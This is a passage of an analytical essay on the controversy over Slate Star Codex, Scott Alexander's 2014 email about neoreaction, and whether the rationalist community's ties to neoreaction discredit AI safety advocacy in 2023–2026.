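Metz's article came out on 13 February 2021. He presented Slate Star Codex as "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" and as the centre of the rationalist community. He reported that Alexander had denounced the neoreactionaries but also given them a platform. He wrote that the commenters included "white supremacists and neo-fascists" and that the blog's list of recommended sites included Land's.

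He also described links between neoreaction and technology investors. Yarvin's company had taken money from Thiel and from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Balaji Srinivasan was a partner. Metz had seen a 2013 email to Yarvin, sent after TechCrunch's article on the movement, in which Srinivasan suggested setting neoreactionary readers on a single vulnerable reporter. This was the most serious item in the *Times* article, and Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) led with it. But Alexander had no part in that exchange. Boing Boing thought the *Times* had combined an important story about far-right investors with an interesting one about Alexander, and had lost sight of both.

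Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, a newsletter by a technology journalist who defended the article, gives a reason for combining them. Thiel and his fellow investors seldom explain their politics in public, so reporters study a blog that some of these investors read. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander later gave a less flattering explanation. He wrote that people who disliked the technology industry wanted to call it right-wing, but its employees favoured Democrats by ten to one, and Yarvin was a convenient exception. Both explanations are plausible, but a blog is not good evidence of what its richest readers believe.

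Robby Soave complained in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* that Metz had not begun to prove the claim about white supremacists. The claim is plausible, since Alexander had grumbled for years about the neoreactionaries who commented on his blog, but Metz gave no idea of how many there were. Kelsey Piper, a journalist and a rationalist, had sensibly suggested that he look at the blog's reader surveys, or at traffic to right-wing sites, to test whether the blog was a gateway to extremism. Metz's article presented this as a demand that he "somehow prove statistically which side was right", and said she felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters. Metz told Davis that he had checked everything with Piper before publication, but by her own account she had been making a practical suggestion.

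Soave and Aaronson both excused the link to Land by saying that he was then known for writing about AI and philosophy and had not yet become a neoreactionary. But Land published "The Dark Enlightenment", the essay that gave the movement its other name, in 2012, before Slate Star Codex opened in 2013. Metz was right that Alexander had recommended a neoreactionary's blog. The recommendation shows that Alexander thought Land was worth reading, which he never hid.

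### Alexander's four rebuttals

Alexander's first rebuttal concerned Charles Murray, a political scientist who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and social class that also discussed racial differences in IQ. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and described Murray as the man who had connected race with IQ. In the next sentence, Metz turned to another post, in which Alexander had noted Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people". A reader would naturally conclude that Alexander agreed with Murray about race.

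The post in which Alexander aligned himself with Murray was about poverty. Alexander was considering whether poor people could retrain for better jobs, and he doubted that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code. He wrote that Murray shared this doubt and that both of them favoured a guaranteed basic income. The paragraph does not mention race, so Metz's wording is misleading.

Alexander, in turn, slightly overstated the difference when he called the position "unrelated" to Murray's notorious one. In the same paragraph he wrote that neither he nor Murray would "reduce all class differences to heredity", which implies that both attribute some of those differences to heredity. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, described the shared view as "hereditarian leftism", meaning that if people inherit much of their ability, society owes more help to those who inherit less. That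 claim is about individuals and classes, but it draws on the same research on inherited intelligence as Murray's book.

When Davis asked about the passage in 2024, Metz agreed that a writer can quote someone on one subject without sharing his other views. But he said that what he had written was true, that the community often discussed these areas, and that Alexander was always "dancing around" them. Two sentences can both be true and still give a false impression of the post they describe. If Metz had better evidence of what Alexander thought about race, he should have printed it. Matthew Yglesias makes a similar point in Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*. He found the Murray passage misleading and odd, because Alexander's "genuinely controversial views about race" were easy to find. His example was a post that many people would find offensive but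 that had nothing to do with genes. It argued that a dollar given to a malaria charity saves as many lives as one person's part in the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter, even on absurdly generous assumptions about the campaign.

Alexander's other rebuttals are less decisive. Metz had reported that Alexander compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Alexander did so in 2014. He said he meant a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and by 2017 he had crossed out the line and asked readers to stop quoting it. Metz was accurate in writing "some," though he could have mentioned the retraction.

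Alexander denied being a bad ally to women in technology. He believed that women are scarce in the industry mainly because girls lose interest in computing by high school, where classes are already about 80 per cent male, and he had written that he found no average difference in ability between men and women. He therefore held the view Metz attributed to him, and the two sides disagreed over whether it was objectionable.

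Alexander's last rebuttal was about his links to right-wing investors. He had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him. He had never met the others in person, but he acknowledged some emails. He and the man he had condemned at length, who must be Yarvin, had written to each other about whether the condemnation was fair. When he relaunched his blog, he had mentioned receiving "very creative suggestions" from Srinivasan on how to deal with journalists, joking that the Geneva Convention ruled them out. The critic Will Wilkinson took this as a sign that Alexander liked to play games with his closeness to such people. The remark shows that Alexander and Srinivasan were on friendly terms and that Alexander did not take the advice.

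Aaronson found no false statements in the article, but he thought it steadily insinuated bad motives. He also thought Metz had missed the people Alexander talked out of extreme views, including readers he persuaded not to vote for Trump. Given Piper's account, Aaronson was slightly too generous about the article's accuracy, but he identified its main fault.

Alexander believed the newspaper was punishing him for the protest over his name, but he offered no direct evidence of this. The Scholar's Stage rejects his explanation, although it judges the article inaccurate. It argues that Alexander was not important enough for the *Times* to plot against, and that a reporter who expects to find prejudice in an online subculture will pick out the details that fit. This explains the Murray passage without assuming malice.

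### The email of February 2014

A few days after the article appeared, Topher Brennan, an acquaintance of Alexander's, posted screenshots of an email dated 20 February 2014. Brennan later deleted them but told Newcomer that they were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment then, and again years later when the philosopher David Thorstad asked him. He has had ample opportunity to deny writing the email, and it is almost certainly genuine.

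The text of the email is still available in *The Scott Alexander Email* by segyges, with hostile commentary. Alexander was continuing an argument from Facebook, where he had promised Brennan a list of things he thought neoreactionaries got right, to justify spending time on them. The first item was human biodiversity, which he called "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". He then asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said so, and threatened to leave the internet or seek "some sort of horrible revenge" if Brennan did.

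His links show what he meant by human biodiversity. One led to a long post on the difference in average IQ between Black and white Americans. Its author reasoned that since intelligence is highly heritable within each population, the gap between them probably has a genetic cause too. That does not follow, because genes can account for most of the variation in height within each of two groups while a difference in diet accounts for the whole gap between them.

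Other items in the email were less controversial. Alexander thought that hostility to IQ tests had led employers to demand college degrees, which put students into debt. He praised neoreactionaries for discussing immigration and liked Yarvin's theory of why modern poetry is bad. He also thanked "Michael", presumably Anissimov, for alerting him that crime had risen tenfold in a century. This is odd because four months earlier, in his Anti-Reactionary FAQ, he had argued that such figures mostly reflect changes in what the police record. He told Brennan he was making "the strongest argument I can", and he seems to have included anything that might support it.

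Alexander also criticised neoreactionary writing in the email, calling it "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold". He said he was criticising the movement partly because posts about it brought his blog five times the usual traffic, and partly to improve it. He hoped its members would keep their criticisms of class and social justice and drop "the monarchy-talk", feudalism, the Cathedral and traditional gender roles. He wrote that becoming a reactionary himself "would both be stupid" and make it harder to spread the good parts.

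He therefore agreed in private with some neoreactionary claims, and went further on race than he did in public. In the FAQ he left the genetic question open, without disclosing that he thought the answer was probably yes, at least in part, or that he hoped his criticism would bring neoreactionaries' better ideas to a wider audience. Readers who relied on the FAQ to know where he stood would have reason to feel misled.

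Nothing in the email supports monarchy or the end of democracy. Alexander had just published tens of thousands of words arguing that monarchy works badly, and in the email he classes it as garbage. This counts against reading "drop the monarchy-talk" as advice to keep quiet about a belief rather than give it up, though a suspicious reader could take it that way.

In his reply to the *Times*, he called it a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood" to imply that he agreed with Murray about race, but the email shows that seven years earlier he thought something close to Murray's view was probably partly right. He may have since changed his mind, though he has not said so about the email. Metz's impression of him was more accurate than he conceded, even though the post Metz cited was not evidence for it.

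Thorstad made the email central to a critical essay on Alexander's record on race. He gives Alexander credit for the FAQ but argues that a person can attack some of a movement's beliefs while holding others, and the email supports this. In *Human biodiversity part 4 Astral Codex Ten*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter dismissed it as mostly "word thinking and social association". That may be a fair criticism of parts of the essay, which also covers Alexander's associates, but it doesn't apply to the email, which is in Alexander's own words.

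Sandifer went much further in her 2022 interview with Current Affairs. She called Alexander "a racist authoritarian" and a gateway to fascism, and claimed that he had "openly said" he was a race eugenicist. In the email he endorsed a claim about race and intelligence that many people would call racist, but he did so in secret and proposed no breeding programme. The charge of authoritarianism also conflicts with his telling Brennan that he wanted the neoreactionaries to give up their support for monarchy.

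## Does the association count against AI safety? (2023–2026)

For ten years, the dispute over neoreaction mostly affected the reputations of a few bloggers. It began to matter for policy after 2023, when governments started to consult people who had come to worry about AI through LessWrong. AI safety, the research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, had developed on sites that Yarvin's followers also used, and its opponents pointed this out.

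Some critics argue that an idea with such origins is suspect. Others say that the people who hold it should not be trusted with policy. A third complaint, often from inside the field, is that the association puts off allies and recruits even if it is unfair.

The question became more urgent on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He gave up equity that would have vested two months later, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. His post had more than a hundred million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with it and put the chance of this happening within ten years above one in ten. Eight days after the resignation, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) explained the origins of such warnings to general readers in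 *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. He described a community that had incubated, among other things, "race science, and an affection for autocracy".

### The argument from origin

The bluntest version comes from SE Gyges, who also published Alexander's 2014 email with hostile commentary. In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) argues that the field's real centre is the group around Yudkowsky and that everyone else in it is "in effect, a smokescreen". The allegation in the title has no bearing on neoreaction. The essay opens with the case for Yudkowsky's influence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited him with getting many people interested in building human-level AI and with helping the AI company DeepMind raise money. In a Bluesky thread the month before the essay, Gyges (2026) had claimed that nearly all arguments about AI safety concern one scenario,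 in which a superintelligent machine escapes control and kills everyone, and that these arguments take place on Yudkowsky's terms.

If a hundred researchers took the same worry about AI from the same essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements would be. Neoreaction got a hearing on LessWrong partly because readers there enjoyed strange proposals, and an outsider may fairly wonder whether the fear of AI got one for the same reason.

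The forum's taste for odd ideas is probably part of the reason neoreaction got a hearing there. But only about 2 per cent of its survey respondents ended up as neoreactionaries, so readers were able to find a strange argument interesting and still reject it. The same taste led them to take the coronavirus seriously early. Since it produces both good and bad guesses, an outsider has reason to check each one.

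The worry about AI also predates neoreaction, which counts against any claim that neoreaction shaped it. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000, seven years before Yarvin's first post. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue a purpose we did not quite intend.

Concern about AI risk also no longer depends on Yudkowsky's circle. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on modern neural networks, signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The rationalists' arguments were well known by then, so the two scientists' judgment was not fully independent of them, but both were very well placed to notice if those arguments were wrong about the technology.

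Duncan accepts most of this. After readers complained that his first essay was one long personal attack, Duncan (2026) separated two claims in *Who Owns the Machines?* The first is that AI is very likely to kill everyone, which he is happy to argue on the merits. He thinks this claim is wrong, or at least wildly overconfident, and compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which deserves somebody's attention but is too unlikely to organise policy around. He says estimates like Hubinger's have no base rate behind them and calls them "vibes with a percent sign". The lack of a base rate is a good objection to the precision of the numbers, but it applies equally to his own view that the chance is low.

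The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander had a similar argument in public that autumn. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that most of the disaster scenarios are preposterous because they treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. He argued that real systems are good at some problems and bad at others, and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he needed only the modest premise that each generation of models will be more capable than the last and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He added that Pinker had doubted further improvement in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The models they argued about in 2022 could not reliably add one trophy to two. By the time of the letter, an OpenAI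 model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander has the stronger argument in that exchange about how capable AI will become. Whether a very capable system would turn on people is a separate question. Duncan fairly compares it to predictions about the internet in 1995, when many people correctly expected it to become enormous and some of them also expected it to bring a golden age of democratic debate. Nobody can settle either question by finding out who read Yarvin. Pinker himself says that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, although Alexander accuses him of passing on claims that people who fear AI can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles".

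Criticizing an idea for its origins can also discredit far more than the critics intend. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) traces the talk of superintelligence to a set of once-fringe beliefs, and its first example is SpaceX's pitch to investors. If those origins discredit the people who fear superintelligence, they also discredit the companies raising money to build it.

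### When a link is evidence

The argument about trust is harder to dismiss because it is about people, and the company people keep can tell us something about them. How much it tells us depends on how much more common the link is among people who share the politics than among people who don't. If the two rates are about equal, a person's link isn't evidence of their politics, however bad it looks.

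Suppose a community has 1,000 members, 20 of whom are neoreactionaries. That is roughly the proportion in LessWrong's surveys, but every number in the table is invented to show the method.

| Link | Among the 20 neoreactionaries | Among the 980 others | How many times more common among neoreactionaries | Chance that a person with the link is a neoreactionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended an event where a neoreactionary was present | 12 (60%) | 294 (30%) | 2 | 12 of 306, or 4% |
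| Invited a neoreactionary to speak | 10 (50%) | 49 (5%) | 10 | 10 of 59, or 17% |
| Said in private that they agreed with the politics | 16 (80%) | 5 (0.5%) | about 160 | 16 of 21, or 76% |

The chance that the charge is true of any given member is 2 per cent. Attendance doubles that to 4 per cent, so the charge is still false for 96 per cent of those who attended. People go to events for other reasons, such as the food, the other guests or an argument.

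An invitation is stronger evidence of shared politics because the host has to decide to issue it. Even so, most of the people who issue one in this example do not share the speaker's politics, because people who don't share them far outnumber those who do. The real figure would vary a good deal with the host, since an invitation from someone who invites only the far right is much stronger evidence than one from someone who invites speakers from every faction.

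Private agreement is by far the best evidence of the three, since people rarely confide views they reject, but it is evidence only about the specific view they agreed with. Alexander's 2014 email is strong evidence of what he then thought about race and intelligence. It doesn't belong in the bottom row of the table, because he dismissed neoreaction's monarchism in the same email.

Critics most often go wrong by counting related links as separate evidence. Two invitations to unconnected neoreactionaries would count for more than one, but five parties with the same group of friends count for little more than one party, because the friendship explains all five. Long lists of connections of the kind Sandifer compiled usually contain a lot of this repetition.

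### The argument from trust

Duncan also wants to test the claim that the people warning about AI are the right people to keep it safe. He writes that looking into the record of somebody who asks for a position of trust is "a reference check", not a personal attack. He is right, because voters can't assess most technical advice directly and have to rely partly on the judgement of the people who give it.

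Duncan's account of neoreaction is less convincing. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese translation of his first essay, includes the passage where he presents Yarvin as another route into the community, alongside Alexander's blog. He cites Yarvin's 2008 programme to liquidate democracy, the constitution and the rule of law, and suggests that a state run like a company would appeal to people who are sure a meritocracy would put them at the top. That is a shrewd guess about why some programmers liked neoreaction, but the surveys show that very few did.

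He also insists that Yarvin was no outsider, because Yarvin posted on the community's forum before he had his own blog, and by 2011 LessWrong's survey included a question about his influence. The forum can only have been Overcoming Bias, whose method Yarvin later attacked. The survey question shows that people were talking about Yarvin, but only the answers would show whether they followed him.

Yudkowsky and Alexander have fairly good records on neoreaction itself, since both publicly rejected the doctrine when most people had never heard of it. The 2014 email counts against Alexander, because an adviser who hides his opinion on one subject might hide it on another. But he has published his views on AI at length for years, including when they were unfashionable, and no comparable email about AI has come to light.

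Duncan gave stronger evidence, unrelated to Yarvin, when he restated the argument in October. He cited a rationalist training organisation that admitted it had responded badly to allegations against a man whose standing it had helped to build. He wrote that people who have "repeatedly failed to build working safeguards inside their own living rooms" now want to write them for everyone else. Running a social scene and controlling an AI system take different skills, but a poor record of acting on complaints about colleagues and friends is relevant because any body that oversees AI companies will have to act on such complaints.

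He also worries that the people who check AI companies are too close to the people who work there. He estimates that an engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area gets to know about 600 colleagues over a decade. If each of those knows another 600, the total is 360,000, roughly the region's whole engineering workforce, so any engineer is about two introductions from any other. He admits that this ignores overlap between the circles. The estimate is quite a good argument against relying on informal independence. It also undermines the use of Yarvin in his first essay, because if all engineers in the region are connected in two steps, a two-step connection to Yarvin is one that everybody has.

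Huxiu summarises the remedy in Duncan's first essay as compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside supervision. These rules are sensible whatever the politics of AI safety researchers.

Gyges concludes more harshly that "these people shouldn't make policy", and one item of evidence does concern the use of power. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an international halt to large AI training runs and wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. Readers can reasonably find this alarming, but he was proposing a treaty that governments would make and enforce. Democracies already enforce treaties with weapons, and doing so does not require abolishing elections.

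A better question about autocracy is who would control AI under a given policy. Duncan fears that a handful of companies will use the public's alarm to lock everyone else out of the technology. A licensing law that did this would concentrate power whatever its drafters thought of Yarvin, and people can assess the law without looking into who its drafters associate with.

### What the association costs

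Even an unfair reputation can do damage, and the usual example is Manifest, a conference on forecasting and prediction markets that began in 2023 and takes place at Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley. In June 2024 *The Guardian* reported that events at the campus had given a platform to people linked to scientific racism. Manifest's speakers included Richard Hanania, a political writer who wrote for white supremacist websites under a pen name in his twenties and has since disowned those articles. Yarvin was not on the programme but held an unofficial afterparty.

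The organisers replied that they had picked guests for their interest in forecasting and that the controversial ones were a small minority. Some attendees complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and calculation, that they had heard far more talk about race and eugenics than they expected. Others had noticed little of it. One commenter there took the afterparty as a sign that rationalists and neoreactionaries no longer disliked each other.

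By the test above, going to Yarvin's party is weak evidence about a guest's politics, and the party itself mainly shows that Yarvin wanted to meet the conference crowd. The invitation to Hanania is stronger evidence about the organisers, because it shows that they were willing to host someone with his past, though he is not a neoreactionary. Both can still keep people away. A Black researcher may expect an unpleasant weekend without believing that the organisers are racists, and an attendance list doesn't show who stayed away for this reason.

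Manifest is not an AI safety conference either, but many newspaper readers won't make the distinction. Richard Ngo's case bears more directly on hiring in the field. Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that a new alignment organisation had offered him a post as a staff research scientist and then withdrawn it because of his public political statements. Researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded the organisation, Resolution, which plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had raised $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving.

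The case concerns right-wing views, not neoreaction as such. After accepting the offer, Ngo told Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, about a politics course he ran, whose topics included the feminisation of academia, racial differences in IQ and anti-white racism. That prompted the decision. By Ngo's account, however, another founder, Geoffrey Irving, was more worried about Ngo's posts on Twitter. Irving hoped to hire academics who were new to alignment and feared they might not join if they saw the posts. He also said he would have done the same over equivalent left-wing posts. Ngo did not get the impression that any particular candidate had objected.

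This account of the founders' reasons comes from Ngo, who thinks their decision was wrong. He argues that researchers need to be free to follow unpopular ideas, and that AI safety has hurt itself by siding with the Democrats and alienating Donald Trump's supporters. On this view, a right-wing colleague would have brought Resolution political influence.

Rationalists disagreed about it at length. Some thought an organisation that could not work with Ngo was cutting itself off from half of America. Another replied that nearly everyone Resolution would want to hire is an AI specialist, that few of these are on the right, and that it was probably giving up less than a tenth of its candidates. One commenter brought up neoreaction directly. He said such ideas had been around the community since its beginning, and that an organisation hoping to attract ordinary academics would want less of them,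 though he did not claim that Ngo was a neoreactionary.

The episode shows that the head of a well-funded organisation thought the harm was serious enough to withdraw an offer from someone he had wanted to hire. It doesn't show how many academics would have stayed away. Measuring that would require finding people who considered AI safety work and decided against it, and asking them why.

The damage among politicians looks limited so far. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the most prominent socialist in the US Senate, posted a video of his conversations with AI experts, including Yudkowsky, about the danger to humanity. His willingness to feature Yudkowsky suggests that an old connection with neoreaction isn't enough to drive away the left. More than two dozen members of Congress also called for action in response to Coxon's resignation.

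### Accelerationists and the Antichrist

The part of the technology industry closest to neoreaction is hostile to AI safety, which complicates all three arguments. Much of this hostility is called accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological change rather than restrain it. According to the magazine The Point, the idea came out of Nick Land's circle at Warwick, where it also became an important strand of Marxist theory. Land later came to defend unrestrained techno-capitalism, along with a theory of race that he calls "hyper-racism".

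A newer movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, appeared online in 2022 and campaigns against limits on AI. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander describes it as Land's accelerationism without the racial theories and with less talk of Land's enthusiasm for robots killing everyone. Alexander opposes e/acc, so he has a motive for linking it to Land, but the debt is public. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm had put money into Yarvin's company, named Land among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. The manifesto also lists "existential risk" among the ideas Andreessen regards as enemies, and calls it a form of murder when people die because the AI that could have saved them was delayed.

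Rationalists who object when critics trace AI safety to a forum with neoreactionaries on it can't consistently refute e/acc by tracing it to Land. The claim that faster AI would save more lives than it endangers should also be judged on evidence.

Peter Thiel's change of side is more striking. He was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and the magazine Arc reports that he invested $2.25 million in DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders in 2010. In 2025 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about existential risk. *The Washington Post* obtained recordings of private lectures he gave in San Francisco that autumn. It reported that he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and that he named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. According to Huxiu's summary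 of Duncan's essay, Thiel counts AI safety advocates among the Antichrist's legion.

Thiel fears that people frightened of a catastrophe will accept a world government to prevent it, and that this government would be a tyranny no one could escape. Yudkowsky wants an international authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI projects, so the two really do disagree. Thiel now treats Yudkowsky as serving the enemy, and Thiel's funding was never evidence that Yudkowsky agreed with Yarvin.

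This hostility rules out the cruder charge that AI safety is neoreaction under another name. When Coxon resigned, Elon Musk, who was building a rival AI system and had worked for Trump's administration, called the affair a psy-op. The two movements could still share some assumptions. Land and Yudkowsky both wrote as if a few clever people had seen what everyone else had missed. Both also expected machines to surpass humans, which Land welcomed and Yudkowsky has spent most of his life trying to prevent.

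Parts of the left distrust AI safety advocates for having once shared a forum with Yarvin's followers, while Yarvin's patrons attack the advocates for wanting to slow AI down.
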